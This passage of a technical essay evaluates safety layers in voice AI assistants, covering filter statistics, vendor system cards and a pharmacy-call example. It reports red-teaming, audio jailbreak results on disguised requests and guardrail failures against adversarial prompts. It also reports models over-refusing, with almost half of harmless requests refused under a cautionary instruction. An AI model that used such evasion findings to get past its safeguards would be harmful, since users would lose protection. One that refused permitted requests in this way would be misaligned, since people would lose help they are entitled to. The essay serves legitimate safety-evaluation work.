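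It is also unclear whether the transcript filter was running. If it was off, the 7% describes what the model said before any filtering, and users of the product might have heard much less of it. If it was on, the 7% is what got past it. OpenAI presents the result as evidence about training, which suggests that the filter was off. However, a footnote to the over-refusal score in the main text mentions conversations that the system disconnects unnecessarily, which refusal training alone wouldn't cause.

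The scores for voice identification and guesses about traits also reflect training. The deployed model correctly refused to identify a speaker in 98% of cases, up from 83% for an early version. It complied with 83% of the requests it was supposed to answer, such as naming the source of a famous quotation. Its accuracy on requests to guess traits rose from 60% to 84%.

### The voice classifier's perfect recall

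The classifier for unapproved voices is the only filter scored separately in the card. Its recall was 1.0 in every language tested, and its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI tested it on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on various human voices.

A recall of 1.0 means that the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation from the approved voice in the test, but OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful" or give the number of samples. If a filter misses none of n independent samples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 samples and 0.3% after 1,000.

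To turn the precision into a false alarm rate, a developer would also need π, the share of test conversations that contained a deviation:

false alarm rate = recall × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision

The published scores are consistent with different false alarm rates, depending on how many of the English test conversations contained a voice deviation. If half did, the classifier wrongly stopped about one harmless conversation in 24. If a tenth did, the rate was about one in 216. OpenAI describes unintended voice copying as rare, so real conversations contain far fewer deviations than either mix, and most of the classifier's alarms in actual use could be false.

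OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal because the system ends the conversation when the voice changes. The card doesn't report how long a user hears the wrong voice before the sound stops.

### Four rounds of attacks by people

OpenAI also hired more than 100 outside testers to red-team the model, which means looking for ways to make it misbehave. They spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. The work ran from March to June 2024 in four phases.

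| Phase | Testers | Version | Conversations | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early model in development | Single-turn | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Early safety measures | Single-turn and multi-turn | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Improved safety measures | Multi-turn | Internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Multi-turn, in real time | iPhone app |

The fourth phase comes closest to a system-level test, because the testers talked to the model through the app customers would use. But the card doesn't report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded. OpenAI used the testers' findings to design some of its numerical tests and, in some cases, to generate training data.

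The testing revealed problems that are not reflected in the scores. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that the safeguards weakened when the input audio was low quality or contained background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, intentionally or not, while it was speaking. All of these conditions are common in phone calls.

OpenAI acknowledges that its synthetic prompts may not represent such conditions, or the range of intonation and cross-talk in real use. The synthesiser can also misread a prompt, particularly one that contains equations or code, which may cause a wrong answer. A transcript of the reply leaves out sound effects, background noise and changes of voice. OpenAI varied the speaker using 27 human voice samples from a wide range of countries, and found no difference in safety behaviour. Voice Engine generated that speech too, so the test did not cover bad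 phone lines.

The card does not report what share of users would hear something unsafe with all the layers running. The refusal scores come closest, if the filter was on during those tests.

### What providers publish now

OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of GPT-Realtime-2 mentions the classifiers that can halt Realtime API sessions, but gives no figures for how often they halt one, how often they are wrong, or how much unsafe speech a caller hears before the session stops.

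The July 2026 system card for GPT-Live gives more numbers. OpenAI tested the models on prompts from users who had agreed to share their recordings, and on synthetic prompts written to cover difficult cases in its safety policies. This table shows the scores for GPT-Live-1 and its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, where a higher score is safer.

| Category | User prompts: predecessor | User prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: predecessor | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
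|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The synthetic set also covers hate and gore, where GPT-Live-1 scored 1.00 and 0.97.

GPT-Live-1 is probably safer than its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. OpenAI built the set of user prompts around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly, and focused the synthetic set on areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. Choosing prompts because one model fails on them lowers that model's score more than a new model's. Because both sets focus on difficult cases, the scores also don't show how often either model gives an unsafe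 answer in ordinary use, as OpenAI points out.

The emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on the synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on the user prompts. OpenAI says the fall isn't statistically significant but doesn't give the number of prompts. It warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer, requests are more ambiguous and some users are persistent.

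The test on user recordings may not have given the model the users' voices. OpenAI says it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates that response. If the model received only the transcript, the test left out the tone, accent and background noise that make recordings valuable. For the synthetic prompts, OpenAI states clearly that the model received audio.

GPT-Live-1 could delegate work to other models during these tests, as it does in the product, so the scores cover more than the voice model. They don't show how well the live safeguards work. The card describes checks that can steer a reply, interrupt it or end the call, but gives no miss rate, false alarm rate or timing for any of them. The red-teamers attacked the model with no system-level safeguards running, which is a good way to find weaknesses in the training but leaves out what GPT-4o's fourth phase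 covered.

OpenAI could probably publish more, since it says its monitoring of GPT-Live lets it measure how common violations are. It also had people hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with the old and new voices to compare how pleasant they were to talk to. It could use the same setup to count mistaken cut-offs.

Google publishes less about safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card from March, reports scores for speech reasoning but none for safety. It lists content the model should not produce, including encouragement of suicide and medical advice that contradicts the medical consensus. For risks and safeguards, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Flash Live is based on. Google ran one capability test, on booking travel, by turning written prompts into speech and sending them through the live interface that developers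 use, and it could test safety the same way.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (August 2026) has no safety scores either. It warns that the translator's voice can shift after a long pause, or stay the same when several people talk in quick succession, but it doesn't say how often this happens. OpenAI's classifier was built to catch voice errors of this general kind.

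In its report on Nova Sonic, Amazon says it moderates inputs and outputs and tests whether the tone of a reply is appropriate, whether the voice drifts from its preset, and whether the model produces music or sound effects. It gives no results for any of these checks. In its report on the Nova 2 family (December 2025), Amazon says that its tests confirm "consistent rejection of unsafe prompts", but again gives no scores for the speech model, Nova 2 Sonic. The content-moderation scores in that report measure how well three sibling models classify other people's text, which Amazon says is not directly related to the models' own safety.

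Amazon's more recent figures are relative. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2* say that the May 2026 version of Nova 2 Sonic reduced drift in the speaker's voice by 52% on an internal dataset. That could mean a fall from 10% of calls to about 5%, or from one call in 1,000 to about one in 2,000. AWS now offers a later model, Nova 2.5 Sonic.

The table lists the figures in each provider's card or technical report.

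| System | Safety of the model's answers | Live filters | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Yes | Voice classifier only | 0.32 s average |
| GPT-Live (2026) | Yes | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (2026) | None | None | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (2026) | None | None | None |
| Nova Sonic (2025) | None | None | 1.09 s average |
| Nova 2 Sonic (2025) | None | None | 1.39 s median |

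Response time is the only measure here that covers a complete system, and it does so only in Amazon's reports, which use Artificial Analysis's measurements. Those measurements don't separate the delay caused by safeguards from other delays. Nova Sonic's median response time was 1.05 seconds in March 2025, and its successor's was 1.39 seconds eight months later. The increase could come from a slower filter, a larger model, or a turn detector that waits longer to decide the speaker has finished.

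### Running the same calls with layers on and off

A developer can find out what each layer contributes by running the same calls with different layers switched on. Alotaibi and Ahmed did nearly this when they tested seven safeguards around a text model. The following invented example shows what the results might look like for speech, with 200 calls that seek an unsafe answer and 200 harmless ones.

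| Layers running | Unsafe speech heard | Average amount in those calls | Harmless calls completed | Harmless calls cut off | Time to first useful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60 of 200 | 12 s | 190 of 200 | 0 | 0.8 s |
| With input filter | 24 of 200 | 12 s | 186 of 200 | 0 | 1.2 s |
| With output filter | 55 of 200 | 2 s | 181 of 200 | 9 | 0.8 s |
| With both | 22 of 200 | 2 s | 178 of 200 | 8 | 1.2 s |

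Adding the output filter to the input filter cuts the total unsafe speech heard from 288 seconds to 44, but it prevents exposure in only two more calls. A developer who looked only at the exposure rate might therefore see no point in adding it. The output filter also causes eight more harmless callers to fail to get what they wanted. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the business, but the developer needs all the columns to decide.

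Trained refusals are also a guardrail layer, and testing a system without them requires a version of the model that has had no safety training. OpenAI's red-teamers began with such a version of GPT-Live to set a baseline. A pharmacy that rents the model doesn't have access to that version, so it can vary only its own filters.

This kind of comparison is harder for live conversations than for single written prompts. Once a filter blocks a question, the caller reacts to the block, so the caller's recorded speech from another version of the call no longer fits. The tester can use a simulated caller that responds to what it hears, but then two calls may differ for reasons unrelated to the filter.

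Testers can run all the filters without letting them act, and log what each would have done and when. From one set of calls, they can work out when each combination of filters would first have intervened. They still need a live test to find out what would have happened after that. The calls should come from staff or simulated callers, because testers should not leave a real person at risk unprotected to collect data.

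Models also give different answers to the same request, so each call needs several runs. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) queries each system three times per item in some of its tests of voice quality. It compares 15 speech-to-speech configurations and tests each one as a complete deployed system. Some of its scenarios involve a bad line, a hostile caller or a caller in a hurry. For these, it collected 3,169 human ratings of how natural 568 replies sounded. The ratings don't measure safety, but a safety test could use the same conditions, which are close to those that worried OpenAI in 2024.

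### Real voices, and listening to the reply

OpenAI's two sets of prompts for GPT-Live contain different requests, so a gap between the scores could come from the wording or the sound. A tester can separate the two by giving the model a real recording and a synthetic reading of the same words. Testing the same words as text would also show how much the results depend on speech at all. Average scores on VoxSafeBench barely changed when human recordings replaced some of the synthetic speech. This suggests that synthetic voices are a reasonable substitute, but it doesn't cover echoes, noise or interruptions, which a tester could add to both the real and synthetic recordings.

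The reply needs the same care, because its transcript may contain words that the voice garbled. In a cascade, a tester can compare the audio with the text given to the synthesiser. According to *EVA-Bench* (2026), an end-to-end test of voice agents, speech-to-speech systems usually provide no such text. Its judge instead receives the assistant's audio, the user's words and the results of any tool calls. If the pharmacy's records list 15 milligrams and the voice says "fifty", the judge could catch the error even if the system's own transcript was correct.

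*EVA-Bench* measures accuracy, and for speech-to-speech systems it skips turns that contain no details such as codes or amounts. A safety test would have to score those turns too, because the system can speak in a cruel or seductive tone in any turn.

Human listeners can judge tone, but what they report depends on their instructions. Amazon asked listeners comparing Nova Sonic with its rivals to ignore gaps in timing. That was reasonable for a comparison of speech quality, but listeners in a safety test should report gaps such as a ten-second silence after a caller mentions an overdose.

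### Failures that a good average can't offset

Even with good measurements, a developer has to decide what counts as passing. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles 995 of 1,000 test calls correctly. In ten of the calls, the caller describes an overdose, and all five failures are among those ten. The assistant scores 99.5% overall but 50% on the overdose calls, which matter most.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tested systems that use a separate speech recogniser and turn spoken instructions into structured commands. Most of the language models scored lower on a measure that took account of the consequences of errors than on the ordinary average. The strictest measure counts an instruction as correct only if the type of action and every critical detail are right, because one wrong detail can invalidate the whole instruction.

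*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes a similar rule for clinical voice systems and divides the evaluation into six domains. A system has to recognise clinically important speech, preserve what the patient meant, fit local medical practice, and recognise risk and pass the patient to a person who is available to help. The patient has to understand the spoken answer and be able to act on it. The sixth domain, governance, applies to all the others.

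Before testing, the developers specify what the system is for, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. Each domain then has its own safety gate, and the gates are non-compensatory, meaning that a high score in one can't make up for a failure in another. In symbols, if s_d is the result in domain d and τ_d is the minimum for that domain, the system passes only when

s_d ≥ τ_d for every domain d

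Hussein illustrates this with an imagined follow-up call in Somali after surgery. The system performs well on average but misses a warning sign, and that one failure could keep it from being used.

This rule suits speech systems because their errors pass from one stage to the next. A system that transcribes a warning sign wrongly may then give a fluent answer to the wrong problem, and that fluency would still raise its average score. However, a system can fail at any of the six gates, so a clinic that sets every minimum very high may reject a system that is better than its current phone service.

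Hussein describes the framework as an untested concept, and nobody has yet shown that clinics can apply it or that patients do better when they do. It sets no universal minimums, so each clinic has to choose its own, and checking a strict minimum for rare emergencies takes a lot of testing. By the same 3/n rule as before, a system that misses none of 300 overdose calls could still miss up to 1% of such calls. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 overdose calls without a miss in each language it serves.

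## Why good filter scores do not prove that a system is safe

Staging thousands of overdose calls in every language is expensive, so a developer may try to infer the safety of the whole system from the scores of its parts. Suppose the pharmacy's input filter, model and output filter each stop 95% of dangerous requests in their own tests. Multiplying the three 5% miss rates suggests that only one dangerous request in 8,000 would get an unsafe answer, but that figure depends on six assumptions.

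| What has to be true | How it could fail in the pharmacy call |
|---|---|
| The test resembles real use | The test clips are clear readings, but the caller mumbles over a television |
| The filter's transcript matches what the model understood | The transcript contains "paint", but the model answers about tablets |
| The verdict comes in time | The caller hears the dose before the filter flags it |
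| The layers' errors are independent | Both filters miss the same slang name for the drug |
| A block takes effect | The application cancels the reply, but stored audio keeps playing |
| The labels match the harm that matters | The filter looks for abuse and passes a polite but wrong dose |

### Tests that don't resemble the calls

Safety classifiers tend to do worse on material from a new source, and the usual tests don't show this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of text models, using 18 collections of prompts. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the classifier for Llama 3.1 scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it.

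The classifiers had partly learned to recognise which collection a text came from. Some collections contained only attacks and others only harmless text, such as office emails, so any feature that revealed the source also revealed the label. A speech filter could learn the same shortcut if all its unsafe clips came from one synthesiser and its safe clips were real recordings.

Guards that companies have released can fail in a similar way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them on written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but scored only 33.8% on new prompts that did not come from public datasets. Even if the new prompts were harder, that can't fully explain the drop, because Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points on them. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some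 of the public prompts or on similar ones.

Unfamiliar material can make a filter miss attacks or block harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection in text. One small neural classifier missed many more attacks when the material was about code, but it still blocked little harmless text. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies kept catching attacks in code but raised more false alarms on legal text. A single F1 score would not show this difference, although missed attacks and false alarms need different fixes.

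A filter's threshold may also work poorly on inputs unlike those used to set it. Developers often set the threshold on harmless examples so that the filter blocks a chosen share of them, such as 5%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) did this for detectors that use a text model's internal signals. They set each threshold once on 200 curated instructions and once on real prompts from chatbot users. The table shows the results, in percent, for a detector called MTK.

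| Model | Threshold set on | False alarms on real prompts | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Curated instructions | 23.6 | 96.5 |
| Llama-2 | Real prompts | 5.4 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3 | Curated instructions | 11.6 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3 | Real prompts | 3.2 | 74.2 |

On other curated instructions, MTK's false alarm rate for Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. A developer who tested only on those instructions would report that the detector catches 96.5% of attacks with 5% false alarms, but no threshold achieves that combination on the real prompts. Across four models, the threshold set on curated instructions produced false alarm rates of 11.6% to 27.2%.

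Setting the threshold on real prompts fixes the false alarms but reveals how many attacks the detectors miss. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, the best internal detector caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across twelve kinds. They also replaced some of MTK's reference examples with examples of an attack it had missed. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. None of the attackers in this study adapted to the detector, and one who did might succeed more often.

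Those results all come from text. Liao and colleagues found similarly uneven results in audio models when they compared their own defence with SARSteer, which shifts a model's activations towards refusal. SARSteer greatly reduced unsafe answers from Qwen2-Audio on two collections of attacks, but the model still gave unsafe answers to 26.9% of the attacks in a third collection.

Tests and use can also differ in language. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on harmful and stereotyping requests that combined text with either a volunteer's voice or background sound. The models gave unsafe responses to 5.1% of the English requests and 10.0% of those in French, German, Italian and Spanish. Yet only 11 of the 38 speech-capable models whose documentation they reviewed had documented safety tests, and nearly all of those tests were only in English.

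Test results can also depend on whether a model has to speak its answers. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that two models wrote much less accurate answers to the same spoken questions when they also had to speak. The comparison measured accuracy, not safety, but it is a good reason to test a speech-to-speech model with speech output turned on.

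The most direct fix is to test the filter on sources, voices and phone lines it was not trained on, and to set its threshold using recordings of the service's own calls. *CorrectGuard* (2026) proposes adding a second model to text guardrails to predict when the guardrail has made a mistake. On unfamiliar datasets, the most consistent versions were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming the guardrail was always right. The benefit tended to shrink as the guardrail became more accurate, and in a live call the second model would need time to run.

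### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

A filter's precision falls when unsafe conversations are rarer than in its test set, even if its error rates stay the same. OpenAI's classifier for unapproved voices, which had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English, shows how large the drop can be. OpenAI does not publish the share of unsafe conversations in its test set, so the following calculation assumes it was half.

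On that assumption, the false alarm rate is about 4.2%, the one in 24 calculated earlier. The table compares a test set of 2,000 such conversations with 100,000 real ones in which one in 1,000 is unsafe.

| | Assumed test set | Assumed real use |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Safe conversations | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Correct alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| False alarms | 42 | about 4,160 |
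| Share of alarms that are correct | 96% | 2.3% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but in the second it cuts off about 42 harmless conversations for every unsafe one it stops.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of unsafe conversations in the test. If only a tenth were unsafe, 18% of alarms in real use would be correct. Assuming an even split may be too harsh, since users would soon notice a voice feature that cut off one harmless conversation in 24. But with unsafe conversations this rare in real use, the filter would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for even half of its alarms to be correct.

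Accuracy can mislead in the same way. According to *CompanionSafe* (2026), Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 73.1% of 1,391 written conversations with AI companions. But 971 of the conversations were safe, so a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 69.8%. If developers published recall, the false alarm rate and the number of safe and unsafe test items, a customer could calculate the precision to expect on its own calls.

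### When the transcript and the model disagree

A transcript filter can score perfectly on written text and still receive the wrong words in a call. Words can be lost even before speech recognition begins. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on 107 people who read the same passage normally and in a whisper. In one setup, a voice activity detector discarded audio before it reached the speech recognizer Whisper. The word error rate rose from 1.0% for normal speech to 42.9% for whispered speech, mostly because words were missing. In another Whisper setup, it rose only from 1.2% to 2.1%.

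If the caller to the pharmacy whispers to avoid waking someone, the transcript may lose the end of the question without showing a gap. The speech-to-speech model may still respond to the missing words. OpenAI warns that its models can detect speech that did not trigger voice activity detection.

A recogniser can also add words that nobody said. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper produced text for 44% of the clips in one collection of non-speech sounds and 76% in another. The paper's fix, which leaves Whisper's parameters unchanged, reduced the 76% rate to under 3%. Some errors turn harmless speech into unsafe text, as *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) showed with children's videos on YouTube.

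Studies disagree about how much transcription errors affect a safety filter. The text judge tested by Ivry and Watanabe lost more than a third of its sensitivity when it used Whisper's transcripts. Whisper-Base also made more mistakes in unsafe turns, where they matter most, getting 5.3% of words wrong compared with 3.0% in safe turns. The unsafe turns were synthetic, but replacing safe turns with synthetic readings raised the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the synthesiser is unlikely to explain the difference.

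Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, found a much smaller effect. They checked 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox, the collection of real speech used in several filter tests, and found that 21% of the transcripts were wrong. Correcting these transcripts by hand improved the text classifiers only slightly and barely changed how often the classifiers raised false alarms on clips that mentioned groups such as women or Muslims.

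Both results can be right. Ivry and Watanabe's judge worked well on perfect transcripts, so transcription errors could lower its performance more. Bell and colleagues' classifiers, one of which was just a list of toxic words, made many mistakes even when the transcript was correct. A developer can find out which situation applies by running the filter on both automatic and corrected transcripts of the same calls.

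The speech model's interpretation can be wrong too. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) describes cases in which a model internally represented a word as a different word that sounded similar. A correct transcript would not reveal such an error.

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) measured how closely speech models that answer in text match cascades built on the same language model, using tasks unrelated to safety. On clean recordings of news stories, Ultravox and its matching cascade almost always chose the same topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. A transcript may therefore be a good guide to what some models understand in quiet conditions. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade less often.

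Background chatter as loud as the speaker widened the gap, lowering Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a Whisper-based cascade. In a noisy room, the filter could therefore approve a harmless request from a correct transcript while the model misinterprets the audio and answers a different request.

Training a filter on imperfect transcripts, as Kang and colleagues did for AudioGuard, helps it tolerate recognition errors, but the transcript can still differ from the speech model's interpretation of the audio. Before answering, the assistant could repeat critical details, such as the drug name and amount, and wait for the caller to confirm them. This would slow the call but expose mistakes in those details before the caller receives an answer.

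### Late verdicts, shared errors and failed blocks

Testing a filter on complete recordings scores a late verdict the same as an early one, even if a caller would already have heard something unsafe, such as a drug dose. A developer can hold the audio back until the filter gives its verdict, and can also score each verdict by how much speech had already played.

Layers that share a transcript or a policy are unlikely to make independent errors, and a shared language model could also make their errors overlap. In 81% of the news stories that Ultravox and its cascade both got wrong, the transcript was correct, so Billa attributes those errors to the language model they share. A guard built from the assistant's language model might likewise misjudge the requests that the assistant misjudges.

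A layer's usefulness depends on how many unsafe answers it prevents when the other layers are already in place. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ten open audio models, with a language model judging the answers. The tests used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all in synthetic speech. The safeguards were VoiceShield, an input filter based on Whisper, and a cautionary instruction to the model. The table shows average results in percent, with the disguised requests averaged over five kinds of attack.

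| Safeguard | Unsafe answers to plain harmful requests | Unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 28.0 | 17.1 |
| VoiceShield | 4.4 | 19.0 | 30.7 |
| Cautionary instruction | 0.3 | 7.7 | 46.1 |

The models already refused most of the plain harmful requests. VoiceShield removed about 38% of the remaining unsafe answers, but it caused almost 14 more refusals per 100 harmless requests. The cautionary instruction prevented nearly all the unsafe answers to plain requests, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests. VoiceShield's effect on disguised requests ranged from almost complete to almost none, so its average effect would be a poor prediction for any particular attack.

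The harmless requests came from JailbreakBench, which matches them to the harmful ones by topic, so ordinary callers would probably be refused less often. But where harmful requests are rare, even a small increase in refusals could affect far more people than the filter protects. Feng and colleagues measured how adding a safeguard changes a model's answers. They did not test commercial systems or live conversations, so their results do not show what a caller would hear.

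Finally, when a filter correctly decides to block speech, the system has to stop the audio. If the application cancels the response but keeps playing buffered speech, testing the filter's labels will not reveal the fault. A tester can find it by deliberately triggering every kind of block and recording the audio at the caller's end. The same test should include a filter that times out and one that fails to start.

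### Labels that don't match the harm

The labels used to train and grade a filter follow someone's definition of "unsafe", which may not match the damage a developer wants to prevent. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 written answers that an automatic scorer had labelled harmful, and only three met a stricter test of whether the answer contained harmful content that someone could act on. The sample is small, but it led them to describe their results as the share of attack prompts detected, not as harm prevented. A filter could score well on such labels by blocking many requests that would have produced answers of no use to an attacker.

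People also disagree about what is unsafe, especially in short recordings. Three annotators per language independently judged the MuTox clips for Bell and colleagues, and all three agreed on toxicity in only 66% of cases. They could not tell whether one insult was a joke, and they often struggled to separate a speaker's own views from a quotation. After discussion, they still considered 40 clips impossible to judge and could not agree on eight others. Most clips lasted two to eight seconds, so longer recordings might have settled some of these cases.

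This disagreement may help explain the low scores of OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni on MuTox, since some of their apparent errors could be on clips that reasonable listeners would label differently. Bell and colleagues recommend that annotators judge the audio before the transcript, because many ambiguous clips became clearer on a second listen. A developer can also group disputed clips separately to see whether a filter fails on clear dangers or only where people disagree.

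A more serious mismatch arises when the filter lacks the information to judge the harm. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes text guardrails for answers to refugees and asylum seekers. The guardrails often approved claims they could not check, such as that an aid organisation existed. They also gave different scores depending on whether the same policy was written in English or Farsi.

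The pharmacy has the same problem. "You can take eight tonight" contains no abuse, threat or forbidden subject, but it could be dangerous depending on the drug, its strength and what the caller has already taken. A better toxicity classifier would not help, because the information needed to judge the answer is in the prescription record.

One fix is to give the guardrail access to tools such as web search. In a demonstration, 35 participants compared guardrails with and without this access. The verdicts agreed in 90% of cases, but in one case the search found a factual error that the guardrail without tools had missed, and the verdict dropped from a pass to borderline. Pakzad reports that a guardrail using Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 4.1 tool calls per run, which could cause a long pause in a phone call. For doses, the pharmacy could check its own records before the assistant speaks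 and give the assistant only approved instructions to read out.

Pharmacists would also need to label the test data. They could mark what a caller would probably do after hearing each answer, and count a dangerous dose separately from a rude remark or an unnecessary refusal.

### What component tests are good for

Component tests take much less time than complete calls. A developer can run a filter on 3,000 recorded requests after every update and compare the results item by item. At five minutes each, 3,000 complete calls take 250 hours of conversation, and a simulated caller may respond differently each time.

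They also help locate a fault, whereas a complete call might reveal only that the assistant had given the wrong answer. Bell and colleagues corrected the transcripts, ran the same classifiers again, and showed that the bias against clips mentioning certain groups came mainly from the classifiers. A better recogniser would therefore have done little to fix it. *Beyond Word Error Rate* traced missing whispered words to the audio stage before recognition.

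Still, improving one part may not improve the whole. When Kang and colleagues compared encoders for AudioGuard, the stronger ones did not consistently improve the complete guardrail. The component test is most useful for finding a likely fix, which the developer then has to check with the other parts running.

A poor component score doesn't prove that a system is unsafe, either. When Feng and colleagues tested plain requests, VoiceShield failed to prevent about 62% of the unsafe answers that the models gave without it. But only 4.4% of the total answers were unsafe, because the models refused most of the other harmful requests themselves. Restricting what a system can do also limits the damage a weak filter allows. For example, the pharmacy's assistant can't order a dangerous refill if it has no access to the ordering system.

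System-level scores can hide a layer that does nothing. If the model refuses every dangerous request in a test, the result will be the same whether or not the output filter works. Savoldi and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-Realtime-2. It gave the fewest unsafe responses of the eight models they tested, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its responses were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. If an update improved its understanding, some of those responses could become unsafe.

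A tester can check whether an output filter is idle by sending it recordings of unsafe replies directly, then repeating the complete calls with the filter switched off. If the filter catches the recordings but the calls come out the same without it, it works but was not needed in those calls. The tester then needs calls in which the model gives an unsafe answer, for example calls that use a deliberately less cautious version of the model.
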